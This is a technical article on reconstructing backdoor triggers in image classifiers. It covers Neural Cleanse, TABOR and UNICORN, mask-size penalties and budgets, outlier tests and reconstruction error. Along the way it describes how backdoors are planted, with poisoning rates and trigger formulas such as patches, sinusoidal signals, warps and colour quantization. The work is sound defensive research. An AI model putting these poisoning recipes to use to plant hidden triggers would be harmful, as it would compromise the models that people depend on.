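# Imperceptibility constraints in backdoor trigger reconstruction: structural similarity bounds, mask-size budgets and reconstruction error in learned input transformations

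## What trigger reconstruction is and why it needs constraints

Trigger reconstruction, also known as trigger inversion or reverse-engineering, is a technique for inspecting image classifiers that may contain a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes a model output a label chosen by an attacker, the target label, whenever the input carries a particular feature, the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. To reconstruct the trigger, a defender uses optimization and a few clean images to search for an input change that activates the backdoor in the finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive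 rounds, though it requires a lot of computation.

The main difficulty in trigger reconstruction is that a great many input changes will push a classifier toward a given label, even in models that nobody has tampered with. Practical methods therefore restrict the search, and the choice of restriction largely determines what they find.

### Planted triggers

The running example comes from *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), which used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, including cats and ships. In one attack, the researchers pasted a 3×3 yellow patch into the upper right corner of some training images, at a poisoning rate of 5%, and changed the labels of those images to the target label. A network trained on this data still recognizes clean photographs, but if the target label is "ship", it labels a cat with the yellow patch as a ship. The patch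 is the planted trigger, and it covers 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels, or 0.9%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label, and it exceeded 95% for every trigger the researchers planted.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a small fraction of the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 images to a face recognition system's training set of about 600,000, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Other attackers control the training process itself, for example because a company has outsourced training to them or because they publish a backdoored model for others to download.

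The trigger need not be a patch. Chen and colleagues also blended a whole picture, such as a cartoon, faintly into each image. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a sinusoidal signal, which looks like faint vertical stripes. The value added at row i and column j is

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m),

where m is the number of columns, f the number of waves across the image and Δ their height. With their settings for 32×32 traffic signs, Δ = 20 and f = 6, each wave is a little over five pixels wide and shifts brightness by at most 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. They describe the result as almost, but not perfectly, invisible.

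Three other kinds of trigger have no fixed pixel pattern. A colour filter, such as Instagram's Kelvin filter, recolours the whole image, changing each pixel by an amount that depends on its original colour. Warping, introduced by *WaNet* (2021), bends the image slightly along a smooth displacement field. Neural networks are good at detecting subtle warps that people tend to miss. Colour quantization, used by *BppAttack* (2022), reduces the number of colour levels, then applies dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to hide visible bands. Wang, Mei and colleagues used a depth of five bits, which gives 32 levels per colour channel instead of the usual 256. At that depth, rounding alone changes a value by at most about 4.

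### What the defender has

The defender has the trained model and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in any input value. Image classifiers suit this kind of search because they are differentiable with respect to their input pixels. The defender also has a small set of correctly labelled clean images. Wang, Mei and colleagues assume ten per class, or 100 images for CIFAR-10, which is 0.2% of the training set. The defender has no poisoned images and does not know the trigger, the target label or whether a backdoor exists.

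Since the defender does not know the target label, they run a separate search for each possible label. The yellow-patch model requires ten searches. Only the search for "ship" has a planted trigger to find, but all ten will return a result.

### The bare search problem

Write M for the model, X for the set of clean images, y for the candidate label and F for an input change, that is, any function that turns one image into another. The classification loss L(M(F(x)), y) is small when the model confidently assigns the changed image F(x) to y. Without constraints, the search is

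minimize, over all F, the average of L(M(F(x)), y) for x in X.

This problem has a useless solution in which F discards its input and always returns the same clear photograph of a ship. The loss is close to zero and the attack success rate is 100%, on a clean model as well as a backdoored one, so the defender learns only that the model can recognize ships.

Ruling out such wholesale replacement does not help much. Suppose F may only add a fixed array v to every image. For a 32×32 colour image, v contains 3,072 free numbers. The evidence consists of 90 images, ten from each class other than "ship", and for each image the score for "ship" need only exceed the nine other scores. That gives 810 inequalities in 3,072 unknowns. The scores vary continuously with the input, so if one v satisfies all the inequalities, every v close enough to it does too, and the inequalities cannot determine a unique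 v. The loss does rank these solutions, but it keeps falling as the model's confidence in "ship" rises, and the change that produces the most confidence need not look like a yellow patch.

### Universal perturbations in clean models

Having many solutions to a trigger search is a problem for defenders because solutions also exist in models without backdoors. An adversarial example is an input altered after training so that the model misclassifies it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single changes that fool a clean network on most images. The distinction between adversarial attacks and backdoors in *Neural Cleanse*, the method by Wang, Yao and colleagues on which most later searches build, therefore does not always hold. It says that an adversarial change works on only one image, while a planted trigger works on arbitrary images.

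"Universal adversarial perturbations" defines such a perturbation as an array v whose size stays below a limit ξ and that changes the predicted label of at least a share 1 − δ of natural images when added to them. The algorithm goes through a set of sample images. If adding the current v doesn't change an image's predicted label, the algorithm computes the smallest further change that would, adds it to v, and projects the sum back to the permitted size. On six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, perturbations that changed no pixel value by more than 10 altered the predicted label of 78% to 94% of images that the search had not used.

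There are also many such perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reshuffled the sample images and reran the algorithm on the same network, they got clearly different perturbations. The normalized inner product, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, never exceeded 0.1 for any pair among five perturbations.

These perturbations had no chosen target, although most of the fooled images ended up in a few dominant labels. In *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, Hirano and Takemoto (2019) took two clean CIFAR-10 networks with about 91% accuracy and searched for one perturbation per class that would send all images to that class. A perturbation with 5% of the average image's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) succeeded on more than 80% of images and was almost imperceptible. Above 10%, the success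 rate approached 100%. Random perturbations did far worse. Hirano and Takemoto used 10,000 images for their search, a hundred times what the defender has here. With so few images, a perturbation may transfer less well to new ones, but the search for a planted trigger is limited by the same shortage.

The defender therefore needs to require a small change as well as a high attack success rate, and to specify how to measure its size. On a mid-grey background, a planted trigger consisting of a pure yellow 3×3 patch alters 27 values by about 128 each. This gives a norm of about 665, or 9% of the average CIFAR-10 norm that Hirano and Takemoto report. Their 5% perturbation, which fools the clean model, has little more than half the trigger's norm but changes roughly a hundred times as many pixels.

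Counting pixels is therefore the better test in this example, but small patches can also change the labels that clean models assign. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a patch of about 22×22 pixels that made a normally trained network give 93.82% of the ImageNet validation images the same label. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, the same share as the yellow patch. Tao and colleagues call such weaknesses natural backdoors because nobody planted them, and found 315 in 56 clean models for images and text.

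Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout the US programme, and that a strong misclassification in the presence of a patch could indicate either a backdoor or an adversarial example. Their evaluation team tried to make the two easier to distinguish by making the test models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable. A defender who receives a model from somebody else cannot do this.

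### The two jobs of a constraint

Constraints on the search serve two purposes. The first is to limit it to triggers an attacker would plausibly use. An attacker wants the trigger to escape notice, and a change that turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a ship is not an attack, because "ship" would then be the correct answer. Tao and colleagues therefore require that the trigger leave a human's classification of the image unchanged. No formula for human judgement is available, so they instead set an upper limit on a computable distance between the original and altered images. Every practical constraint on visibility makes a similar substitution.

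The other job is to exclude solutions that exist in clean models. A constraint can do one job well and the other badly. A limit on visible change removes the solution that pastes in a photograph of a ship, but it admits universal perturbations, which are nearly invisible by design. A limit on the number of changed pixels excludes those perturbations, but it also excludes the colour filter, the warp and the quantization, because each alters pixels all over the image. If the attacker planted one of these, the defender has removed the true answer from the search. Reese and colleagues make the same point about the filter triggers in their test models, noting that many reconstruction methods assume a compact patch and that a global colour change violates this assumption.

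The conflict arises because planted triggers are small in different senses. In Tao and colleagues' classification, a patch changes few pixels, a blended image or sinusoidal signal changes no single value by much, and a warp produces a small sum of squared differences. A colour filter is not small by any of these pixel measures, so they measure it in the internal features of a neural network instead. Wang, Mei and colleagues respond by letting the search learn a transformation of the image and applying the size limit to the transformed version. That flexibility makes it harder to exclude false results, and they note that such a search can return general transformations with no specific connection to the backdoor.

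### Three standards of recovery

Whether a search succeeds depends on what counts as recovering the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared reconstructed and planted triggers in three ways, which correspond to three increasingly strict standards.

Under the functional standard, a reconstructed trigger only has to work. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) defines this precisely. For each change z in a set Z of admissible input changes, g(z) is the probability that the model assigns the target label to a random image from another class after z is applied. Any z with g(z) at or above a threshold τ is a correct answer, whether or not it resembles the planted trigger. This definition doesn't require the model to contain a backdoor. If Z includes universal perturbations, a clean model can have correct answers too, so the constraints that define Z have to exclude them.

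Under the feature standard, the reconstructed trigger must also produce the same internal activity as the planted one. Wang, Yao and colleagues picked out the 1% of neurons in the network's second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to the planted trigger. They counted the two triggers as similar if the reconstructed trigger also activated those neurons and clean images did not. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) argues that other triggers can activate the same backdoor. In its geometric description, the planted trigger moves images into a backdoor region of the internal feature space, and an alternative trigger is a different input change that moves them into the same region. This region may be only part of the space that the model labels as "ship", so a universal perturbation could produce that label by moving images into another part. It would then meet the functional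 standard but fail the feature standard.

The pixel standard requires the reconstructed trigger to match the planted one in location, shape and colour. A 2×3 orange patch in the right corner might pass both other tests but would fail this one. How much an exact match matters depends on the purpose. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), researchers long cared less about exact reconstruction than about finding the target label, partly because a poor match was often good enough for repair. Once the target label is known, retraining the model to ignore even randomly generated images in place of the trigger can bring the attack success rate below 30%. *Isolate Trigger* also argues that precision now matters more because newer attacks hide the trigger among ordinary features of the source class, and an imprecise search tends to recover those features instead.

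In practice, a defender can check only the functional standard. The other two require comparison with the planted trigger, which researchers normally have only in experiments where they planted it themselves.

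## Limits on mask size in pixel space

Between 2019 and 2022, most trigger reconstruction methods tried to make the trigger cover as little of the image as possible. They followed Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues presented in 2019 as a way to both search for triggers and test for backdoors. Later researchers mostly kept its formula but changed how they measured or enforced trigger size.

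### The search in Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger by a mask m and a pattern t (Δ in the original notation) and applies it to an image x as

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t,

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The mask holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and all colour channels share it. At 1 the pattern replaces the pixel completely, at 0 the pixel stays as it was, and values in between mix the two. For the yellow patch, the mask has nine ones in the upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, and the pattern is yellow at those nine pixels. Zeros and ones would be enough to describe such a patch, but a gradient search needs quantities that it can change in small steps, so the mask may take fractional values.

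For a candidate label y, the search solves

minimize, over m and t, the average of L(M(x′), y) for x in X, plus λ|m|.

Here |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its entries. If every entry is 0 or 1, this is the number of covered pixels. The weight λ controls how strongly the mask's size is penalized. If λ is too high, the mask becomes so small that the trigger fails, and if it is too low, the trigger works but the mask is larger than necessary. The search adjusts λ as it runs so that the reconstructed trigger succeeds on more than 99% of the clean images.

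The search program in Wang (2018), *visualizer.py*, starts with λ = 0, so at first it accepts any trigger that works, whatever its size. After ten consecutive steps with a success rate of at least 99%, it sets λ to a positive value. From then on, with the default settings, it multiplies λ by 1.5 after another ten such steps and divides it by about 1.8 after ten consecutive steps below 99%. The mask shrinks until the trigger begins to fail, then grows back a little. The program keeps the smallest mask that reached 99%, and it stops early once λ has moved in both directions and the best mask has almost stopped shrinking. If no mask reaches 99%, it returns the last one it tried, so every label gets a mask and a norm.

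The defender repeats the search for each label, which takes a long time when there are many. For YouTube Face, a face recognition task with 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. Wang, Yao and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping all the searches early, then completing only those for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random.

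### Why the planted trigger limits the size of the answer

Suppose the planted trigger has mask m* and pattern t* and works on every clean image. The pair (m*, t*) is then one of the candidates in the search for the target label. The smallest successful mask cannot be larger than any particular successful mask, so if δ(y) is the norm of the smallest mask that sends all images to label y, then

δ(target) ≤ |m*|.

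For the yellow patch, δ(ship) is at most 9. The searches for the other nine labels have no such candidate, so their answers depend on how large a change the model needs when nobody has planted a shortcut. Wang, Yao and colleagues expected that change to be much larger:

δ(target) ≤ |m*| ≪ δ(y) for every uninfected label y.

The left inequality follows from the definition of a minimum. The right inequality rests on the assumptions that attackers want a small trigger and that clean models are hard to fool with a small patch. The natural backdoors described earlier show that the second assumption can fail.

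Even the left-hand inequality depends on three conditions. First, the planted trigger must meet the same success threshold as the reconstructed one. On test images, three of the four triggers that Wang, Yao and colleagues planted fell short of 99%, with rates between 97.03% and 97.40%. Strictly, the bound does not cover these models unless the triggers reached 99% on the training images used in the search. Second, the search must find the true minimum, and gradient descent can stop at a larger mask that no small step improves. Third, the planted trigger must fit the formula. The bound does not apply to a warp, which has no fixed pixel pattern.

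The bound also limits only the mask's size, so a mask of norm 8 in the lower left corner satisfies it just as well as one on top of the yellow patch.

### The outlier test

Ten searches give ten norms, and the defender has to decide whether one of them is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) for this, because a few extreme values hardly affect it. Suppose the norm for "ship" is 8 and the other nine are 40, 45, 48, 50, 52, 55, 58, 60 and 66. The median is 51, and the MAD is the median distance from 51, which is 6.5. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 9.6. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its norm from the median, divided by this scaled MAD. For "ship", the index is 43 / 9.6 ≈ 4.5. The test flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its norm is below the median, so it flags "ship". The next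 smallest norm, 40, has an index of only 1.1.

Wang, Yao and colleagues applied the test to six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They had infected four using the BadNets attack, which here meant poisoning the training data with a white square. The other two came from the developers of the Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger to strongly excite chosen neurons in a trained network and then retrains the network to respond to it. The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones.

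The test also flagged 23 uninfected labels in the backdoored YouTube Face model. If the norms were normally distributed, about 2.3% of the 1,283 labels, or 29, would fall below the cutoff by chance. Wang, Yao and colleagues did not consider this a serious problem, because retraining the model to ignore the falsely flagged triggers as well reduced its accuracy by less than 1%.

### How minimization shrinks the trigger

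The search looks for the smallest trigger that works, and in all six models it returned a smaller mask than the attacker's. The squares in the first four models were white and in the lower right corner.

| Model | Planted trigger | Planted mask norm | Reconstructed mask norm | Reconstructed as share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4×4 square | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 4×4 square | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
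| YouTube Face | 5×5 square | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig (faces) | 24×24 square | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | square, 7% of the image | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | text and symbol, 7% of the image | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

The norms on the right are sums of fractions, so a norm of 171.11 does not mean that 171 pixels changed. In the four BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one. It was missing some pixels in the MNIST and PubFig models, and many of its pixels were not white in the models for colour images.

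Wang, Yao and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. First, the model may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour during training, so a slightly different change activates the backdoor more effectively than the original. Second, the objective penalises every covered pixel, which removes pixels the backdoor does not need. The rule for λ makes this pruning thorough because it keeps increasing the penalty for as long as the trigger works. A planted trigger with many redundant pixels can therefore lose most of its area, as in PubFig.

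In the two Trojan Attack models, the reconstructed triggers appeared in other parts of the image and looked nothing like the planted ones. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain that this attack cannot adjust its chosen neurons without side effects on others, so many different triggers activate the backdoor. The search returns the smallest one it can find. In these models, the reconstructed and planted triggers also had few of their most important neurons in common.

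The pixels missing from the reconstructed trigger mattered little for repairing the model. Retraining the PubFig model on correctly labelled images carrying the reconstructed trigger lowered the planted trigger's success rate from 97.03% to 6.09%. Retraining with the planted trigger itself lowered it to 1.41%.

### Minimizing the mask and capping it

Unlike a penalty such as λ|m|, a mask-size budget sets a fixed upper limit, |m| < β. For UNICORN (2023), Wang, Mei and colleagues set β to 10% of the input space, although their mask lies in a learned representation of the image. For a mask over the pixels of a 32×32 image, a 10% budget would limit the norm to about 102.

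Masks of norm 9 and norm 90 are equally acceptable if both are within the budget. The search can therefore keep redundant pixels from a planted trigger that fits within the limit, but it can also include irrelevant ones. A penalty on mask size, by contrast, is always lower for the smaller mask, so its errors tend towards triggers that are too small.

A budget can also exclude large triggers that a penalty would leave among the candidates. A 16×16 square covers 25% of a 32×32 image, so under a 10% budget the search can succeed only if part of the square, or some other small change, also activates the backdoor. A penalty also gives each label a norm that the defender can compare with the others. With a budget, two labels may both use most of the allowance, and the defender then has to tell them apart by something other than size, such as how often the triggers succeed.

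### Where the size assumption fails

Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square trigger on GTSRB from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels, and the reconstructed masks grew with it. Beyond 14×14, or 19% of the image, the mask norm for the target label was no longer distinguishable from those of the uninfected labels, and the anomaly index fell below 2. The largest detectable trigger covered about 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face.

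These limits differ because the test compares labels with each other. In the invented example above, a label counts as an outlier if its norm is below 51 − 2 × 9.6, or about 32. If the uninfected labels had needed masks twice as large, with the same spread, the threshold would have been about 83. The detectable size therefore depends on how much of an image the defender must overwrite to make the model predict an uninfected label. According to Wang, Yao and colleagues, a model with more labels requires larger changes to produce the uninfected ones, so a larger planted trigger can still be an outlier. MNIST has 10 labels, GTSRB 43 and YouTube Face 1,283.

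The comparison also becomes unreliable if an attacker infects many labels at once. In GTSRB, this happened once more than eight labels had their own backdoors. Every infected label still had a smaller norm than every uninfected one, but there were too many small norms for them to stand out. Several triggers for the same label cause a different problem, because each search returns only one trigger. When Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine squares at different positions for one label, a single run found and repaired only one of them. Three rounds of detection and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

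A trigger that alters the whole image may violate the size assumption. In 2023, Wang, Mei and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models with eight kinds of planted trigger and measured how often the reconstructed triggers worked on new images. The success rate was 92.40% for the patch, 90.75% for the blended picture and 89.69% for the sinusoidal signal. It was lower for the three colour filters (between 63% and 74%), the warp (61.90%) and colour quantization (55.83%).

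The blended picture covers every pixel, yet Neural Cleanse handled it almost as well as the patch, which is possible because mask entries can be fractional. Blending a fixed picture into an image at 20% strength is the same as setting every mask entry to 0.2 and using the picture as the pattern. On a 32×32 image this mask has a norm of 205, and the search can look for a smaller part of the picture that still works. A colour filter has no fixed pattern for the search to find. *BEAGLE* (2023) argues more broadly that a reconstruction method that works against one attack may fail against another, so a defender who does not know the attack cannot rely on that method.

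### Penalties on scatter and position

Even for patches, a small norm did not guarantee that the search would recover the planted trigger. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined the false triggers that this kind of search produced for traffic sign models. Some were very large or scattered across the image. Others were compact and of a plausible size but covered the traffic sign itself. A third group covered the planted trigger but extended beyond it.

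Their method, TABOR, added four penalties to the classification loss to discourage these results. The size penalty adds the L1 norm to the L2 norm, the measure used earlier for universal perturbations. It applies to the mask and to any colour in the pattern outside the mask.

The scatter penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask entries:

s(m) = Σ (m(i, j) − m(i, j+1))² + Σ (m(i, j) − m(i+1, j))².

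For a mask of zeros and ones, this measure counts the borders between covered and uncovered pixels. The nine-pixel yellow patch in the corner has six such borders, while nine separate pixels in the middle of the image have 36. Both masks have an L1 norm of 9, so Neural Cleanse penalises them equally, while TABOR penalises the scattered pixels more. TABOR also applies the measure to the pattern's colours outside the mask.

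To control position, TABOR blacks out the pixels under the mask and penalizes the trigger if the model no longer recognizes the image's true class. A mask in an empty corner passes this check, but one that covers the number on a speed limit sign does not. The fourth penalty is for triggers with unnecessary pixels. TABOR places the reconstructed trigger alone on a black background and penalizes it if the model does not assign it the target label. The idea comes from methods that explain a classifier's output by finding the smallest part of the image that is enough to produce it.

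All this requires more assumptions about the attacker. Guo and colleagues considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of the image, because a trigger in the middle might hide what the picture shows. They later acknowledged that an attacker could violate such assumptions to escape detection.

Guo and colleagues measured trigger mismatch in pixels by comparing the reconstructed mask with the planted one. Precision is the share of the reconstructed mask that lies within the planted mask, and recall is the share of the planted mask that was recovered. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 if either is very low. For an 8×8 white square in the lower right corner of traffic sign images, Neural Cleanse had an F1 score of 0.578 and TABOR had 0.966. On ImageNet models, Neural Cleanse never recovered more than 14% of the planted area.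 For a 100×100 black square in the lower right corner, its reconstructed mask did not overlap the planted trigger at all.

*Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, the simpler 2020 conference version by Guo, Wang and colleagues, kept only the size penalty and replaced the others with a pruning step after the search. This step applies the reconstructed trigger to clean images and looks for a second, smaller mask that keeps just enough of each altered image for the model to assign the target label. The final trigger is the part of the pattern under this second mask. The average F1 scores for 20 infected models per dataset were as follows.

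| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.584 | 0.680 |
| GTSRB | 0.447 | 0.638 |
| ImageNet | 0.110 | 0.424 |
| LFW (faces) | 0.186 | 0.259 |
| YouTube Face | 0.172 | 0.272 |

TABOR was better on every dataset, but its scores of below 0.3 on the two face datasets still mean a poor match. It is unclear which penalty or step produced the gain. The GTSRB averages in the table equal, to three decimals, the averages of the individual scores in the 2019 version, although the method had changed in between. Guo and colleagues left testing the components separately to future work. The Neural Cleanse average for ImageNet may be too high because it appears to include a misplaced decimal point. The 2019 results list an F1 score of 0.616 for a trigger with precision 0.598 and recall 0.033, which together give 0.063. With that correction, the average would be about 0.08.

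Much of the improvement in detection came from a new outlier test, which replaced the mask norm with a score based on how much of the trigger the pruning step removes and how often the trigger works. False triggers tend to lose more pixels and succeed less often. On ImageNet, the original Neural Cleanse identified the target label without errors in 2 of 20 infected models. Applying the new test to Neural Cleanse's own triggers increased this to 15. The full TABOR method identified the label without errors in 16 models, and in the other four it found the target label but also flagged others.

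Neural Cleanse's poor results in these experiments conflict with the earlier ones. Guo and colleagues report that it missed all five white squares in the lower right corner of GTSRB images, from 6×6 to 14×14 pixels, while Wang, Yao and colleagues had used it to detect squares in this range on the same dataset. Guo and colleagues attribute the failures to changes in the number of false solutions as a trigger's size, shape and position vary. That does not explain why the method detected similar squares in the earlier models. Each group trained its own models, and differences in training or search settings may have contributed.

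### Replacing the mask

Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), traced the oversized triggers to the product that Neural Cleanse optimizes, m ⊙ t, where m is the mask and t is the pattern. A small change in a mask entry alters the image in proportion to t − x, where x is the original image, and a small change in the pattern alters it in proportion to m. The search therefore gets almost no information about which colour would help where the mask is nearly zero, or about whether to cover a pixel where the pattern matches the original colour. As a result, it can get stuck far from the smallest trigger.

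The L1 norm causes a further difficulty because it is the same for ten mask entries of 0.1 as for one entry of 1. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, Tao, Shen and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to look for a trigger that turns planes into dogs. The trigger it found changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them only slightly, and worked on 66% of the test images. The faint changes were still necessary. When the researchers removed the weakest ones step by step, the success rate began to fall quickly at about 150 pixels. A defender would like to minimize the number of changed pixels, known as the L0 norm, but this number changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for the search. Tao, Wang and colleagues describe the 2022 method as an approximation to the L0 norm.

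The method drops the mask and gives each colour value of each pixel two variables, p for brightening and n for darkening. With u(z) = ½(tanh z + 1), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, the altered image is

x′ = clip(x + 255·u(p) − 255·u(n)),

where "clip" keeps every value within the valid range. The penalty adds u(p/10) and u(n/10) over all pixels, taking only the largest value among the three colour channels each time. As in Neural Cleanse, its weight changes during the search according to the success rate.

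Two variables are necessary because a single tanh function running from full darkening to full brightening would place "no change" in the middle, at the steepest point, where the search would rarely settle. With separate curves, a pixel stays unchanged when p and n are both strongly negative. Both curves are flat there, so small adjustments have no effect on the image.

The penalty also discourages faint changes. Brightening a pixel by 10% of the full range adds about 0.45 to the penalty, and brightening it almost completely adds about 0.72. Ten faint changes are therefore penalized about six times as much as one strong change, whereas the L1 norm would penalize them equally. In the plane-to-dog example, the new method found a trigger that changed 39 pixels and worked on 83% of the test images.

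The gains were larger on ImageNet. In eight searches on a clean network, Neural Cleanse changed more than 25,000 of about 50,000 pixels and reached an average success rate of 42.25%. Tao, Shen and colleagues' method changed between 432 and 675 pixels in seven of the searches and 822 in the other, and its success rate averaged 62.26%. These figures show that the new method had a better optimizer, but they don't measure how accurately it reconstructs a planted trigger, because the network had none.

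The researchers showed two examples of planted triggers from TrojAI, the competition in the US programme mentioned earlier. Neural Cleanse changed 381 pixels in the first and 616 in the second, while the new method changed 86 and 351. A smaller reconstruction is not necessarily closer to the planted trigger, as the PubFig trigger showed. An overlap score such as F1 would not have shown which reconstruction was closer either, because these models respond to the trigger at varying locations.

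Smaller triggers improved detection only slightly in that competition. When Tao, Shen and colleagues added their optimizer to K-Arm, a leading detection method that was almost 90% accurate, its accuracy on 300 models rose by 2%. A better optimizer also shrinks the triggers for uninfected labels. On a clean network for reading house numbers, the average size fell from 55.11 with Neural Cleanse to 32.83. The outlier test improves only if the target label's trigger shrinks by more than the others.

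In four models that contained a warping backdoor, Neural Cleanse produced anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, below the cutoff of 2, while the new method produced indices between 2.25 and 3.15. The attacker had distorted the whole image, but Tao, Shen and colleagues found that the models had learned to respond to low-level features such as curly lines. Changing relatively few pixels could therefore reveal the target label, even though the change bore little resemblance to the planted warp.

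## Learned transformations and their reconstruction error

UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but applies them to a different representation of the image, learned during the same search. The same formula can then describe colour filters and warps as well as patches. But the mask-size budget becomes harder to interpret, because the representation determines how much of the image one mask entry controls.

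### Moving the mask out of pixel space

Wang, Mei and colleagues define a backdoor trigger as a mask m and a pattern t that turn an image x into

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t).

The function φ converts the pixels of an image x into another set of numbers, and φ⁻¹ converts them back, so that φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x. The mask and pattern are applied to φ(x) in the same way that Neural Cleanse applies them to pixels. If φ is the identity, the formula reduces to the Neural Cleanse formula.

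An image with two pixels is enough to show what φ adds. Let a and b be their brightness values, and let

φ(a, b) = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

The first coordinate measures the overall brightness of the pair and the second measures the contrast. This φ is its own inverse. It turns the image (0.2, 0.6) into (0.566, −0.283). If the mask covers only the first coordinate and the pattern sets it to 1.131, the result is (1.131, −0.283). Applying φ again gives (0.6, 1.0), so changing one masked coordinate has brightened both pixels by 0.4.

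The same trigger turns (0.2, 0.4) into (0.7, 0.9). The first pixel starts at 0.2 in both images but ends at 0.6 in one and 0.7 in the other. No fixed mask and pattern over pixels can produce both results, because they would make each pixel's new value depend only on its own old value.

Wang, Mei and colleagues sort existing attacks by the space in which the attacker makes the change. Patches, blended pictures and sinusoidal signals belong to pixel space, colour filters to signal space, warping to feature space and colour quantization to numerical space. They define φ explicitly only for pixel space, where it is the identity, but one for quantization is easy to construct. Any colour value from 0 to 255 can be written as 8q + r, with q between 0 and 31 and r between 0 and 7. If φ stores q and r separately, a trigger that replaces every r with 4 leaves 32 possible values per channel, much as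 *BppAttack* does before dithering. For example, 203 is 8 × 25 + 3 and becomes 204.

### What a 10% budget covers

The quantization mask covers every r, which is half of the coordinates, so it exceeds UNICORN's 10% budget even though it changes no colour value by more than 4.

Frequency representations have the opposite problem, because they need many coefficients to describe a small patch. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, writes an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. One colour channel of a 32×32 image has 1,024 pixels and therefore 1,024 coefficients, one for each wave. Every wave extends across the whole channel, so changing one coefficient changes all 1,024 pixels. Conversely, a 3×3 patch on a plain background changes nine pixels but all 1,024 coefficients. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*,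 observed a related effect in real triggers, where small patches add strong high-frequency components that are rare in natural photographs.

In this representation, a 10% budget covers about 102 coefficients per channel. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so a mask over the 102 lowest ones could replace most of what a viewer recognizes. The result might be a blurred ship overlaid with the fine detail of a cat. In pixel space, a binary mask within the same budget would leave at least 90% of the pixels unchanged.

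The range of the pattern matters too. Pixel values lie between 0 and 255, so a mask entry of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 2.55. A learned representation has no natural range, and UNICORN's formal constraints set none for the pattern t. If every mask entry is 0.01 and every pattern value is 2,000, each coordinate c becomes 0.99c + 20, a shift of about 20, yet the mask uses only a tenth of the budget. A program can prevent this by clipping the pattern, but the clipping limit then matters as much as the budget.

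Using the budget still means assuming that the attacker's trigger is small in some representation that the search can find. Reese and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of trigger reconstruction, because complex or adaptive triggers may not be small in feature space either.

### Two networks and a round trip

The defender does not know φ and cannot search over all possible functions. Wang, Mei and colleagues therefore approximate φ with a neural network P and the inverse of φ with a second network Q. Both are U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image in steps and then enlarge it, with direct connections that carry fine detail from the shrinking layers to the enlarging ones. The two networks have the same design, so the output of P has the same dimensions as an image. For CIFAR-10, that output contains 3,072 numbers, so a 10% budget allows a mask norm of about 307 if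 every number has its own mask entry.

The search optimizes P and Q together with the mask and pattern. Since nothing in their design makes Q the inverse of P, the search adds the constraint

‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ < α, with α = 0.01 by default.

The left side is the reconstruction error, the difference between an image and its round trip through both networks.

Without a limit on reconstruction error, the two networks could bypass the mask-size budget. An empty mask reduces x̃ to Q(P(x)), so the networks could apply a trigger themselves while the mask norm stayed at zero. They could not change the image arbitrarily, because UNICORN separately requires the altered image to look similar to the original. The limit on reconstruction error forces an empty mask to return nearly the original image, so any larger change must come from the mask and pattern.

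How closely the reconstruction matches the original input depends on the norm. Wang, Mei and colleagues do not specify which norm they use or whether they average it over the pixel values. The possible readings differ by a factor of more than 500, assuming colour values run from 0 to 1 during the search.

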